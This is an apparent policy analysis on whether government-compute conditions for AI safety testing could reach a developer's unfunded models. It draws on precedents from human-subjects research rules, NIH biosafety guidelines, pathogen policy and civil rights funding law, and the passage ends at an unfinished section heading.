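The Energy Department's safety review probably covers only the funded project. US rules protecting research participants have a similar limit, since they mainly cover federally supported studies. But for years an institution could check a box on a form to put all its other human research under the same rules and federal oversight. Most institutions did so in the 1990s. Federal officials later tried to require broader coverage but gave up, and in March 2026 they removed the box.

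### The Common Rule and its review boards

The basic federal regulations on human research date from 1974, when Congress was responding to a series of highly publicised abuses. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 14 other departments and agencies adopted a single set of rules, the Common Rule, according to the history in *Human Subjects Research Protections* (Federal Register, 2011). The Department of Energy and the NSF, which hand out public compute, follow it.

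The Common Rule usually requires researchers to get and document participants' informed consent. An institutional review board (IRB), a standing committee inside or outside the institution, also has to approve the research. It reviews a study at the start and has traditionally reviewed it again at least once a year. The full committee considers most studies with more than minimal risk. A single member can approve some low-risk studies, and some kinds of research, including certain studies in schools, are exempt.

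According to Coons's *FWA Revisited*, an institution's leaders may not approve a project that the IRB has rejected. That is a much firmer check than the Energy Department's safety review, in which the project partners themselves decide what to do about a bad result.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate but similar rules for studies of the products it regulates, such as new drugs. Whether those rules apply depends on the product being tested, so a drug company can't avoid them by paying for its own trial.

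### What an institution signs

By law, anyone who applies for Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) support for human research must assure the department that it has an institutional review board (IRB) to review the work. Institutions do this through the Federalwide Assurance (FWA), a written promise to follow the rules. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, approves the assurance, and other federal departments can rely on it for research they fund. There were 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to OHRP's 2025 paperwork filing, *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*.

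OHRP's *Assurance Process FAQs* describes the assurance as "not project specific". An institution signs once for all its federally supported human research and renews every five years. OHRP used to require small organisations, in most cases, to file a separate assurance for each HHS award, and it considers the single form a reduction in their burden. It estimates that the current form takes 20 minutes to complete and that checking all the forms costs the government about $400,000 a year. The IRB reviews, which the institution has to arrange, take more work than the form.

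The signatory is usually a president, chief executive or chancellor, because OHRP wants someone senior enough to influence how the whole institution behaves and to take legal or administrative action. The assurance can include parts of the institution that operate under other names, such as a university hospital, but not organisations the signatory has no authority to represent. A testing condition written this way would cover a developer's own divisions but probably not a sister company, which the Energy Department's contract also leaves out.

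The FAQs are stricter about subcontracting. An institution that receives a direct HHS award for human-subjects research generally has duties under the assurance even if another institution's staff do all the work with participants. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't avoid a testing duty just by paying another firm to do the training.

An institution must promptly report serious or continuing violations, unexpected problems that put people at risk, and any suspension or termination of IRB approval. OHRP then assesses whether the institution's response is adequate and can investigate. If another department is the sole funder, OHRP refers complaints to that department.

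OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, dated 2017, says the office can restrict, suspend or end its approval of an institution's assurance if the institution fails to renew or update it properly. The form also warns that false statements could invalidate the assurance. An institution needs an assurance before it can spend HHS award money on non-exempt human research, so a university without one could lose the use of that money for all such studies, including those where nothing had gone wrong.

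### Principles, binding rules and the box

Suppose a university runs a federally funded asthma trial and a charity-funded sleep experiment. Until the 2026 revision, its assurance could apply to the two studies in three ways.

- The **statement of ethical principles** covered both studies. The university promised that a statement of principles would guide all its human research, whoever paid for it.
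- The **binding rules** covered the asthma trial, because the federal government supported it.
- The **box**, if the university checked it, extended the binding rules to the sleep experiment and gave OHRP the power to investigate it.

The statement of principles applied most widely but probably had the least effect. An institution could write its own statement or adopt an existing text, such as the Belmont Report of 1979, which is based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Promising to be guided by the statement didn't require an IRB to review the sleep experiment.

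The binding rules were narrower, but the terms defined federal support broadly, as "any funding or other support". Free time on a government supercomputer would presumably count. A condition on public compute could borrow that wording so that a developer couldn't avoid the condition by claiming it had received a service rather than money.

The box is the closest of the three to developer-level scope, but the institution chose it. The institution could extend the Common Rule alone or add HHS's extra protections for pregnant women, newborns, prisoners and children. If a university that had checked the box joined a privately funded study with several other institutions, it had promised to apply the Common Rule to its own part even if its partners had not.

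In *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance* (2024), the OHRP analyst Kelly noted that institutions were often surprised to learn they had given OHRP authority over research without HHS money, and that this confusion could lead them to fail to report incidents. So even a voluntary duty can fail if the people running the projects don't know that someone higher up has accepted it.

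### Why institutions checked the box and later unchecked it

There is more evidence on why institutions left than on why they signed up. One reason to sign up was state law. In a December 2020 webinar that Coons reported, a compliance adviser explained that New York and Virginia have their own rules for human research, which apply to institutions that don't agree to follow the Common Rule for all of their studies. Checking the box let an institution deal with one set of rules. It also made a study's funding source less important, which is convenient when a researcher starts with a charity grant and wins a federal one halfway through.

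Institutions may have left the box checked partly out of habit. Susan Rose, who ran human-subjects protection at the University of Southern California (USC), said that unchecking it "had never crossed my mind" until she heard about it at a meeting.

More than three-quarters of institutions checked the box in the 1990s, according to IRB Advisor's *Experts* (2013). OHRP was only set up in 2000, so that figure must describe an earlier version of the assurance. By about 2012, 37% of research organisations had unchecked the box completely, according to OHRP data. Another 32% extended only the Common Rule to all their research, without the extra protections for groups such as children.

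By subtraction, about 63% of institutions still applied at least the Common Rule to all their human-subjects research, a decline from the 1990s. AAHRPP accredits programmes for protecting research participants, and 51% of the institutions with its accreditation had unchecked the box completely. These institutions presumably had some of the more careful programmes, so unchecking the box doesn't look like a sign of neglect. AAHRPP also supported the change, and both Rose and an official at the hospital group Aurora Health Care first heard of it through AAHRPP.

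The main complaint was that the rules required too much paperwork for harmless studies. Rose gave the example of a volunteer who gets dry eyes from filling in an on-screen questionnaire, which USC would previously have had to report. Once it unchecked the box, USC could approve some low-risk unfunded studies for two years at a time and treat others as exempt. Stanford stopped requiring annual reviews for about 1,000 active nonmedical studies and cut its application for studies of existing medical records from 22 pages to six.

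The officials argued that this gave them more time for dangerous research. That's plausible, but the evidence is mostly their own word. Rose said USC hadn't measured how much time it saved, and the article gives no figures on whether participants were safer or less safe afterwards.

A separate track for unfunded work also added some administration. USC had a long list of requirements it could and couldn't relax, and researchers had to tell the office immediately if they received federal money. Stanford audited studies at random, asking researchers about their funding and requesting their last three signed consent forms. A developer under a model-level testing duty would need similar checks, because a model that began on private chips could move to public ones during post-training.

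### Wider protection by internal policy

Institutions that unchecked the box usually still protected people in unfunded studies. USC told its researchers that protections had to be equivalent regardless of who was paying. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Institutional Authority for Human Research Protection* describes an assurance that covers only federally supported research and a university policy that provides equivalent protection for the rest.

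Nothing in the Common Rule required this. The institutions already had IRBs, trained staff and forms for their federal work, so they could fairly easily apply much the same standards to other studies. Aurora initially relaxed its procedures only for studies that stayed inside the organisation. More than 50 research organisations had joined the Flexibility Coalition, which USC started in 2011 to find ways to loosen procedures without harming participants.

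This is decent evidence that institutions sometimes choose to extend a duty from some projects to others. But it comes from institutions that were willing to describe their policies publicly, and there is no count of how many institutions had such a policy or followed it. An institution that decides what "equivalent" means can also interpret it loosely.

Former members of an advisory committee that HHS dissolved in 2025 have formed a private successor, NACHRP. Its first project is a simpler review for minimal-risk research outside the federal rules, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026). Riskier studies would still go to the full IRB, even without federal funding. Molly Klote, a former director of OHRP, supported the idea but warned institutions not to start until they had written a policy and trained their staff in it.

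When an institution replaces the box with an internal policy, it mainly removes outside enforcement. The university can still require consent and IRB review for the charity's sleep experiment, but OHRP can't investigate if the university ignores its own policy.

### Two attempts to make wider coverage compulsory

In July 2011 HHS asked for comments on a major revision of the Common Rule. One idea was to extend the rule to all human-subjects research at any US institution that received any funding for such research from a Common Rule agency, including studies that private donors paid for. Research on genetic engineering already had an institution-wide rule of this kind.

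The case for the change was that many studies had no federal oversight even though they "may involve substantial risks to the subjects", according to the notice in the Federal Register. Many people had also called for legislation to extend the protections further, according to the summary table *Regulatory Changes in ANPRM*. The change would also have put the extra studies under federal oversight, HHS explained in answers to common questions, so an internal policy would not have been enough.

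Even under this version, a private clinic with no federal grant could have run the same study as a university without coming under the rule. Similarly, a condition on public compute would not reach developers that use none, even if it covered all the models of those that do.

The 2011 notice also included an argument against a wide rule, though HHS didn't present it that way. Critics had complained that IRBs spent too much time on minimal-risk research, which left less time for studies that could seriously hurt someone. HHS wanted to match reviews more closely to risk while extending the rules. This makes sense because extending the rules without simplifying them would have sent many more surveys to boards that were already busy.

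By 2015 the proposal had shrunk to cover only clinical trials that took place at federally supported US institutions and that the FDA didn't already regulate, according to the Life Sciences Law & Industry Report (2017). It would have excluded most surveys and interviews. That left a fairly narrow set of trials, perhaps including those of a talking therapy or a surgical technique.

The final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017), dropped even this version. The Life Sciences Law & Industry Report attributes the decision to negative public comments. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Final Rule 'modernizes' protections for clinical trial participants* (2017) reported that the Association of Clinical Research Organizations, a trade group for companies that run clinical research, applauded OHRP for limiting which trials the rule covered.

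The objections were probably similar to the reasons for unchecking the box. More than a third of institutions had already refused to extend the federal rules to their other research, and a compulsory rule would have removed that choice for at least their clinical trials. It would also have brought back federal investigators, whom some institutions had deliberately kept out. Aurora's official said she recommended unchecking the box to "limit OHRP's jurisdiction to studies that have federal funds".

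Institution-wide conditions may still be possible, but HHS failed to adopt one even after it narrowed its proposal from all human research to a small class of trials. It failed even though the institutions involved relied on federal money far more than a large AI company does.

### The removal of the box

The box was an option OHRP had chosen to put on its form. It had never been part of the regulations, so the 2017 rule didn't remove it. According to the rule's preamble, OHRP intended to remove the box, but in the spring of 2024 Kelly was still explaining to institutions how it worked.

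OHRP began the paperwork for removing the box with a comment period that ended in January 2025. One of the two people who responded pointed out that the removal would affect which protections applied in states such as Virginia. OHRP replied that it had considered state law and had delayed the change so that institutions could talk to their legislatures. It also confirmed that institutions could keep applying the Common Rule to all their research as internal policy, without federal oversight of the extra research.

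The Federal Register (2025) carried a further notice on 13 June, and OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) listed removal of the box among the planned changes, with comments due by 14 July. The plan then seemed to stall. Report on Research Compliance noted that OHRP had lost staff, including its director, after layoffs and a hiring freeze, and hadn't followed up by January 2026.

The change came two months later. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) told institutions that the filing system would go offline on 12 March for the update and should return on 23 March. The new form, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, has no box and no statement of ethical principles. HHS announced in its April/May newsletter that the form was in use.

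The form now covers only human-subjects research that a Common Rule department or agency conducts or supports. OHRP said it made the change to reduce burden and to clarify which research the regulations apply to. It didn't claim that the wider coverage had failed to protect anyone.

Removing the option could have awkward effects in New York and Virginia, where institutions had used it to avoid a second set of rules. State lawmakers who rely on a federal form risk having a federal office change it. A state would take the same risk if it excused AI developers from its own testing law because they had accepted a voluntary federal condition.

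### Why AI testing is a harder case

The studies that universities moved out of federal oversight were mostly low-risk ones, such as surveys and reviews of old medical records. Eric Mah, a NACHRP speaker, thought that unfunded research with more than minimal risk was "probably a small proportion of the research out there". Many of the riskiest privately funded studies are drug trials, which come under FDA rules anyway. The binding part of the assurance therefore leaves fewer risky studies without federal oversight than its wording suggests.

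The universities' fairly good reason for preferring a narrow duty doesn't apply to a large AI developer, which is likely to be in the opposite position. Its riskiest work is probably the unfunded part, and no federal equivalent of the FDA has to test that work before release.

An IRB is a standing office that handles many small projects, so one more survey adds little work, though hundreds become a burden. A frontier developer, by contrast, releases few major models. Covering the whole company might add only a handful of tests a year, but each could need specialist staff, a lot of computing time and access to an unreleased product. A developer would probably complain less about forms than about delay and risks to secrecy.

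Developers would face the same problem as the universities if they had to test every fine-tuned variant and small trial model. A condition could instead sort models by capability, much as IRBs sort studies by risk. It could apply to the whole developer but require full testing only for models above some level of capability, with a short notice or no review for the rest. Somebody would have to set that level and check that developers weren't placing their models just below it.

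OHRP approves assurances from more than 12,000 institutions and leaves the review of studies to IRBs, while CAISI evaluates AI models itself. A similar condition on public compute could require a developer to keep its own review board, report serious problems and accept government investigations. This would cost the state much less than testing everything itself. But an IRB can judge much of a study from its plan and consent form, whereas a board reviewing a model needs experiments on the model, and the developer would be running them on its own product.

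The box on the assurance form is a poor model for getting access to a developer's private work. Institutions could withdraw by filing a new form, and many did after deciding the burden was too high. An AI company would have stronger commercial reasons to withdraw, and it might do so just as its models became worth testing. It might well keep testing them internally, as universities kept their IRBs, but that wouldn't give government testers access to the models.

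## Genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens: rules that follow any federal grant

HHS gave up on a compulsory rule for all human-subjects research at funded institutions, but its National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has had such a rule for genetic engineering for years. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must apply NIH's safety rules to all its work in that field, including experiments funded by a company or charity. Federal policy on dangerous pathogens has also covered some private work, though the July 2026 version requires much less of it than of funded work.

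### The scope clause in the NIH Guidelines

The rules are the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. Roughly, they cover DNA or RNA that researchers have joined together, copied or made chemically, and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain it.

The current Guidelines, from April 2024, apply to US research "conducted at or sponsored by an institution that receives any support" from NIH for this kind of work. The compliance section makes following them a condition of NIH funding, "irrespective of the source of funding" for the individual experiment.

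If an institution receives NIH support for even one genetic engineering project, the Guidelines apply to all its genetic engineering projects, according to NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009). NIH grants for other research don't trigger this rule. If a university's only NIH grant pays for a survey about sleep, the Guidelines don't apply to its gene-editing laboratory.

The phrase "conducted at or sponsored by" prevents two easy ways of avoiding the rule. If a start-up uses its own money to do research in a university's laboratory, the university must still apply the Guidelines because the work is conducted there. If the university pays an outside laboratory to do the work, the Guidelines still apply because the university is the sponsor. They usually wouldn't cover a professor's spinout with its own building and investors. An "institution" can be any public or private entity, so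 a company with an NIH grant has the same duties as a university, but the definition doesn't mention parent companies or subsidiaries.

If an institution develops genetic material with NIH funds and later sponsors or takes part in tests of it on people, those tests must also comply with the Guidelines. Merely supplying the material doesn't count as taking part. A condition on public compute could similarly apply to derivative models for as long as the recipient helps develop them.

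Outside the United States, the rules cover only research that NIH supports and the same kind of human tests, not an institution's other genetic engineering. An AI developer could avoid a clause like this by training in a foreign data centre.

### Committees, incidents and the loss of grants

Each institution must set up a standing institutional biosafety committee. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of its grant terms, the committee checks that experiments have adequate procedures, staff and facilities. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post their committees' minutes online, with some redactions.

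The review depends partly on how dangerous the organism is. NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups, from those that don't make healthy adults ill to those that can kill and usually have no treatment. Researchers can't start some experiments, including any that put engineered genetic material into people, until the committee approves them.

Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days, as NIH (2026) explains in a comparison of its current and proposed rules. They must report some exposures immediately, including any possible exposure in the two most secure types of laboratory.

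If a privately funded project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its own funding for genetic engineering at that institution. Colleagues could therefore lose their grants because of one researcher's charity-funded experiment, which gives the university a strong reason to supervise it. NIH can also require its prior approval for any or all genetic engineering projects there, including those it doesn't fund.

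This rule is much stricter than the optional box in human-subjects assurances, because an institution can opt out only by giving up NIH money for the whole field. A company with one small grant could do that far more easily than a large university.

### A draft with a wider trigger

In August 2026, five months after HHS removed that box, NIH proposed a wider rule for laboratory safety. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), *any* NIH funding would extend the rule to an institution's other research, so the sleep survey grant would now count. The policy would cover natural disease agents, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), as well as genetic engineering.

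NIH wants to offset some of the extra work. A committee could let one or a few members approve certain low-risk experiments. Institutions would handle minor incidents without reporting them to NIH, but would still have to publish the incident reports online. Each institution would also sign an assurance, valid for up to four years, that it will follow the policy.

The comment period closed on 19 October. The draft was still under consideration in mid-November, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. The 2024 Guidelines therefore still apply.

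### Dual-use research, from 2014 to 2026

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate biology that someone could misuse to cause serious harm, such as work that shows how to make a virus spread more easily. A 2012 US policy required federal agencies to look for it in the projects they funded. A second policy, issued in 2014 and effective a year later, placed duties on research institutions.

Federal funding for any life sciences research could bring an institution under the 2014 policy, but the policy covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. ASPR, the preparedness office in HHS, said the government had kept the list short because such oversight would be new to many institutions. The policy also covered privately funded work on a listed agent if the institution took federal money for life sciences. An institution could choose to review other research, but that review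 had no federal oversight, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*.

The 2024 replacement greatly lengthened the list of agents and experiments. Its main scope clause covered research that federal agencies fund or sponsor, and a separate section covered private work at federally funded institutions. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that same week President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace it.

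The 2025 order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. NIH's interim notice extended the suspension to "unfunded collaborations/projects", according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. But the notice was about ending NIH's support, so a private project with no link to NIH seems to have been outside it, even at a funded university. The order's only provision for private research was to give the White House science office 180 days to develop and implement a strategy to govern and track it, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*.

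The policy now in place is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies and drops the list of agents, so an experiment with any biological agent could qualify. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays. What happens next depends on the funding:

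- If the federal government would pay, the experiment can't go ahead with federal money if it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. If it only might count, an independent federal board has to review it first.
- If somebody else pays, the institution must report the research to its main federal funder once a year. The government "strongly encourages" it to have plans to prevent such research, but the policy doesn't ban the experiment.

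A university could therefore host an experiment that the government refuses to fund, and report it months later. If the experiment involves genetic engineering and the university takes NIH money for research in that field, the NIH Guidelines still apply, so the university's biosafety committee may have to approve the experiment first. The university must also have internal policies for "identifying and addressing" this kind of research, whoever funds it, and agencies could interpret that requirement strictly.

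The penalties are harsher than under the NIH Guidelines. An institution that fails in its oversight or reporting can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it may also face claims under the law against defrauding the government. The review board can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that a project doesn't qualify. Researchers make these declarations when they apply for federal money, so private projects seem to escape the audit.

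Much of this isn't operating yet. Agencies had until about 17 November to issue guidance, but in mid-November Harvard Medical School's list still included no NIH guidance for this policy. Projects that NIH had already flagged remained on hold.

The 2026 policy suggests a compromise for public compute. A developer could submit the models it trained on public machines for testing and report its other powerful models once a year. The state would learn from these reports that the other models existed, but not how dangerous they were. An annual report might also come too late if the developer releases a model within weeks of finishing it.

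### Why the funding source shouldn't matter

A virus that escapes from a charity-funded experiment is as infectious as one from a federally funded experiment. If a rule is meant to protect staff and neighbours, it makes little sense to apply it only to the federally funded experiments in a lab. ABSA (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH for a framework for assessing biological risk that "operates regardless of funding source".

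Funded and unfunded projects often share rooms, freezers and technicians, so an accident in one can expose people working on the other. A single standard covers both and, as in human-subjects research, saves the institution from tracing who paid for each experiment.

The argument about hazard applies fairly well to AI, but the practical reasons less so, because a developer's private models may be in a different data centre from its funded ones, with different staff. Testing them would then be extra work for the developer and the testers.

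The argument also supports a broader rule than a funding condition can impose. If the danger doesn't depend on who pays for the research, a consistent rule would cover every laboratory, including those without federal grants, and that would require a law.

### Companies that take no federal money

The United States has no overarching federal statute on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer the dangerous agents and toxins on its list, including private companies. A company that modifies an unlisted virus without federal funding is generally outside federal biosafety policy.

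Some of these companies must still follow the Guidelines for other reasons. NIH's 2009 answers mention local ordinances, state rules and private funders that require them. NIH (2012) noted that other federal agencies, such as the Energy Department, may also require them. A company with no NIH grant could therefore still have to follow them under a contract with another agency.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the remaining laboratories or their risky experiments. The new annual reports won't fill this gap, because they come only from institutions with federal funding.

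There is also little evidence on how many companies comply voluntarily. The Guidelines have a section for these companies, which covers how to get a committee approved and how trade secrets are protected. A company might well follow it to reassure investors or neighbours. But in August 2026 NIH was still asking the public for ways to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it doesn't fund, which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with how many were complying.

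The July policy "strongly encourages" unfunded institutions to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. That warning could persuade a small biotech firm that hopes for a federal grant, but it gives a company that never plans to apply no reason to change.

### Objections about burden and authority

COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the research that needs review and places "substantial new burdens" on institutions. The 2026 policy is broader still because institutions must check all their life sciences research, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. ABSA wants broader coverage of hazards but lighter review for well-understood, low-risk work, and NIH tries to do both in its draft.

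Vague definitions make a broad duty more burdensome, because an institution can't quickly rule out its harmless projects. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the July policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.

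They have some evidence. Of the 40 projects that stopped in 2025, about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. But those projects were federally funded, so a rule with a narrow scope would have covered them too. The problem was the definition of dangerous research. A developer-level testing condition with a vague threshold for "dangerous" models could cause the same problem across many more models.

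The objection about legal authority is harder to answer with better drafting. The Guidelines and the dual-use policies bind institutions as terms of their awards. When the government proposed the 2014 policy, it said each agency would add the terms under its own statutory powers. An agency can set rules for a university that wants its money, but it has no agreement to enforce against a company that doesn't take it. The July policy acknowledges this in its first footnote: "Additional statutory action is required" to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by everyone in the United States. The footnote leaves the options for private research to a working group, although the 2025 order's deadline for a strategy had passed more than eight months earlier.

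## Civil rights law and the constitutional limits on funding conditions

The biosecurity policy of July 2026 left open how far a funding condition can reach without new legislation. Congress has settled that question for the civil rights duties that come with federal money. One grant brings a whole university under these duties, but most private companies owe them only at the plant or facility that received the aid. For an AI developer, the rule for companies would be close to site-level scope. An agency that wanted a wider testing condition would probably need a statute, and developers might still challenge the condition on First Amendment free speech grounds.

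### Grove City College and its financial aid programme

Title IX, a 1972 US law, bans sex discrimination in any education "program or activity" that receives federal money. Grove City College, a small private college in Pennsylvania, had consistently refused government aid to stay independent, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984). But some of its students paid their fees with federal grants. Although nobody had accused the college of discriminating, the Education Department asked it to sign an assurance that it would follow Title IX, and the college refused.

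The Court first decided that the college was receiving federal money, which triggered the law's conditions, even though the grants went to its students. By similar reasoning, a cloud company that accepts public compute vouchers might count as a recipient, although the Court has since excluded firms that merely benefit from aid to somebody else.

The college did better on coverage. According to a summary by U.S. Courts, the department could demand an assurance only for the financial aid programme, because the grants benefited only that programme. The college's sports teams and science departments therefore had no obligations under Title IX. This limit has the same weakness as model-level scope, because student grants free up a college's own money for other things, much as public compute frees up a developer's own chips.

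The college also argued that the condition violated the First Amendment. The Court disagreed, partly because the college could avoid the condition by giving up the money. The college then left the federal grant programme straight away and the federal loan programme in 1996, according to The Aquila Report's *The Grove City College Case*. So even a narrow condition can drive away a recipient that dislikes federal oversight in general. Some AI developers might similarly object to letting government testers see even one model.

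### The Civil Rights Restoration Act

Congress reversed the ruling on coverage four years later, over President Reagan's veto. In the *Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987* (1988), lawmakers declared that the Supreme Court had "unduly narrowed" the civil rights laws and that they wanted to restore the laws' "broad, institution-wide application". They redefined a "program or activity" as "all of the operations of" an organisation if any part of it receives federal aid, and put this definition into four laws on discrimination by sex, race, disability and age.

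If one physics laboratory at a university receives a federal grant, the civil rights duties apply to everything the university does, including admissions, sports and privately funded research.

Congress wrote a separate rule for private companies, which is still in the US Code in the same words, as the text on govinfo shows. It has two routes to company-wide coverage and a narrower default:

- If the aid goes to the company "as a whole", the duties cover the whole company.
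- If the company is "principally engaged" in education, health care, housing, social services, or parks and recreation, the duties also cover the whole company, whichever part got the aid.
- Otherwise they cover only "the entire plant or other comparable, geographically separate facility" that received it.

The Act doesn't define "as a whole". In its report on the bill, the Senate committee gave the federal rescue of the carmaker Chrysler as an example, because that money was meant to keep the entire company out of bankruptcy. In the committee's view, money for a limited purpose, such as job training, didn't count, even if the company could choose which facilities used it. Courts can consider the report, but it isn't law.

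The Act also gives no reason for applying the narrower rule to most companies. The listed fields are mostly public services, so Congress may have wanted private firms in those fields to have the same duties as public bodies. The narrower rule matters less because a separate law bans job discrimination by most private employers, whether or not they take federal money. By contrast, no federal law requires a developer to test the models that a narrow condition misses.

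### A developer with compute at one data centre

The civil rights laws apply to public compute only if it counts as federal aid. The government's standard regulations on race discrimination count free or deliberately discounted use of federal property as aid, so free time on a public supercomputer probably qualifies. A lease at full market value, as under the 2025 order on federal sites, probably doesn't. A testing condition that applied only to recipients of federal aid could therefore have missed the companies leasing those sites entirely.

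Suppose the government pays for chips at a company's data centre in Ohio so that it can build a chemistry model there. The company also serves its coding assistant from Ohio, and it trains its flagship chatbot in Texas. The money is for a stated project, so it probably doesn't go to the company "as a whole", and the company isn't mainly in health care or any other listed field. A testing duty that followed the plant-or-facility rule would cover everything at the Ohio data centre, including work on chips the company bought itself, but not the chatbot's training in Texas.

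The site wording of Executive Order 14141 would have done nearly the same, but the order's duty applied only on the federal land. The civil rights rule would probably also cover a second hall that the company built next door on its own land, as part of the same plant.

The rule is much harder to apply when the government owns the machine. If engineers in San Francisco log in to a supercomputer in Tennessee, it isn't obvious which facility has received the aid. Only the San Francisco office belongs to the company, and its staff may work on every model the company makes, so a duty covering "all of the operations" there could approach developer-level scope. Congress wrote the rule with factories in mind, where the workers, equipment and product are usually in one place. A drafter who borrowed it for AI would have to specify whether a model belongs to the place where it is designed, where it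 is trained or where its weights are stored.

The table applies the 1988 definition to several kinds of recipient.

| Recipient and support | What the civil rights duties cover |
|---|---|
| A university gets free supercomputer time for one laboratory | The whole university |
| A general AI company gets chips for one data centre | That data centre |
| The same company gets money to save it from bankruptcy | The whole company |
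| A start-up that mainly provides health care gets compute for one project | The whole start-up |
| A joint venture between a university and an AI company gets compute for one project | The whole joint venture, but not the AI company behind it |

These results are almost the reverse of what safety testing needs. The university would have the widest duty though it is unlikely to have a frontier model, while a large AI company could keep its best model outside the condition by training it at another site. But the Act is evidence that Congress can set different scopes for different recipients in one law. Congress could reverse the pattern for AI, and it has accepted company-wide terms in its subsidy for chip factories.

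### Certifications that covered "any programs"

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to use civil rights certifications to extend funding conditions to recipients' work that the government didn't fund. Following several executive orders, the housing and transport departments added terms to grants they had already awarded to 31 cities, counties and local agencies. One housing term required a recipient to certify that it didn't operate "any programs" that broke federal anti-discrimination law. The transport department's version covered "any programs" promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) that broke those laws.

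In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in *County of King v. Turner* (2026) that these certifications were probably unlawful where they covered programmes without federal funding. The court covers the western states, including California, where many AI developers are based. It reasoned that the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress, so an agency can add one only if Congress has authorised it. Title VI, the law on race discrimination, lets agencies enforce its rules only in programmes that receive federal aid. The departments could still require recipients not to discriminate in federally funded programmes.

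Judge Bumatay, who dissented on most of the other conditions, agreed with this part. He noted that the government's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that a broader certification went beyond Title VI. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody was still defending the broader certification.

The majority also doesn't discuss the 1988 definition, which is odd in a case about what counts as a funded programme. Under that definition, a grant to a city's transport department should cover everything the department does, funded or not, but usually not the parks department. A certification about "any programs" the city runs is too broad even under that definition. Still, a duty limited to "programs receiving aid" can cover a lot of work that the aid didn't pay for.

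Another term had recipients agree that following anti-discrimination law "in all respects" was material to the government's decision to pay them. This matters because the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against anyone who defrauds the government, generally makes recipients liable only for false statements that are material. The majority blocked this term too. Judge Bumatay thought it was "no big deal", since a jury would still decide whether a particular violation was material. An AI developer that certified it had submitted all its models for testing could similarly face a fraud claim over a small unfunded model that somebody had knowingly left out.

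### Whether an agency needs a statute

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an agency needs some statute to support a company-wide duty, and the harder question is how specific that statute must be. The housing department relied on a catch-all clause that let it set other terms to carry out its homelessness programme "in an effective and efficient manner". The majority thought this clause allowed only terms that helped the programme serve the purpose Congress designed it for. Judge Bumatay thought Congress had left the choice of terms to the department, and that judges should check only whether that choice was reasonable.

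The same dispute could arise over an AI programme. If a law directs the Energy Department to support AI research and set suitable terms, the department could easily justify requiring tests of the funded chemistry model. Requiring tests of the company's unfunded chatbot would be harder to justify. The department could argue that it needs to know whether a company it trusts with powerful computers is handling dangerous models carefully. That argument would probably succeed under Judge Bumatay's approach, but it might fail under the majority's unless the law mentioned the company's other work.

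One decision should not be given too much weight. The court upheld most of a preliminary injunction, so it was judging which side was likely to win. The case also involved detailed grant laws and terms that were added after the award. The Energy Department's funding agreements for AI fall into a looser legal category, and both sides settle the terms before signing. NIH's genetic engineering rules have also covered unfunded research for years. But a developer challenging a company-wide testing clause would surely ask which statute allowed it, and an executive order wouldn't be enough.

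The condition also has to be clear. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared federal funding to a contract, which a recipient must accept "voluntarily and knowingly". That case was about a state, but the Court has since applied the comparison to private recipients, including a physical therapy company in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022).

The Ninth Circuit applied the *Pennhurst* rule to a funding condition on checking immigration status. Recipients had to use a particular federal database or an "equivalent" system that the government approved, and the government admitted that whether a system was good enough would probably depend on a later decision. The court thought nobody could knowingly agree to such a condition. A clause requiring "any safety tests the government considers appropriate" would have a similar problem.

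A condition that reads only "recipients must submit to safety testing" would be risky. A court might well decide that it covered only the funded model, because the recipient had no clear warning of anything wider. The drafter would need to state that the duty includes models trained without public compute, whether it includes affiliates, and when the testers get access. Listing every test in advance would be a mistake, since the tests change quickly. Naming the office that chooses them and limiting what it can require would probably be enough.

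### Three Supreme Court cases on speech

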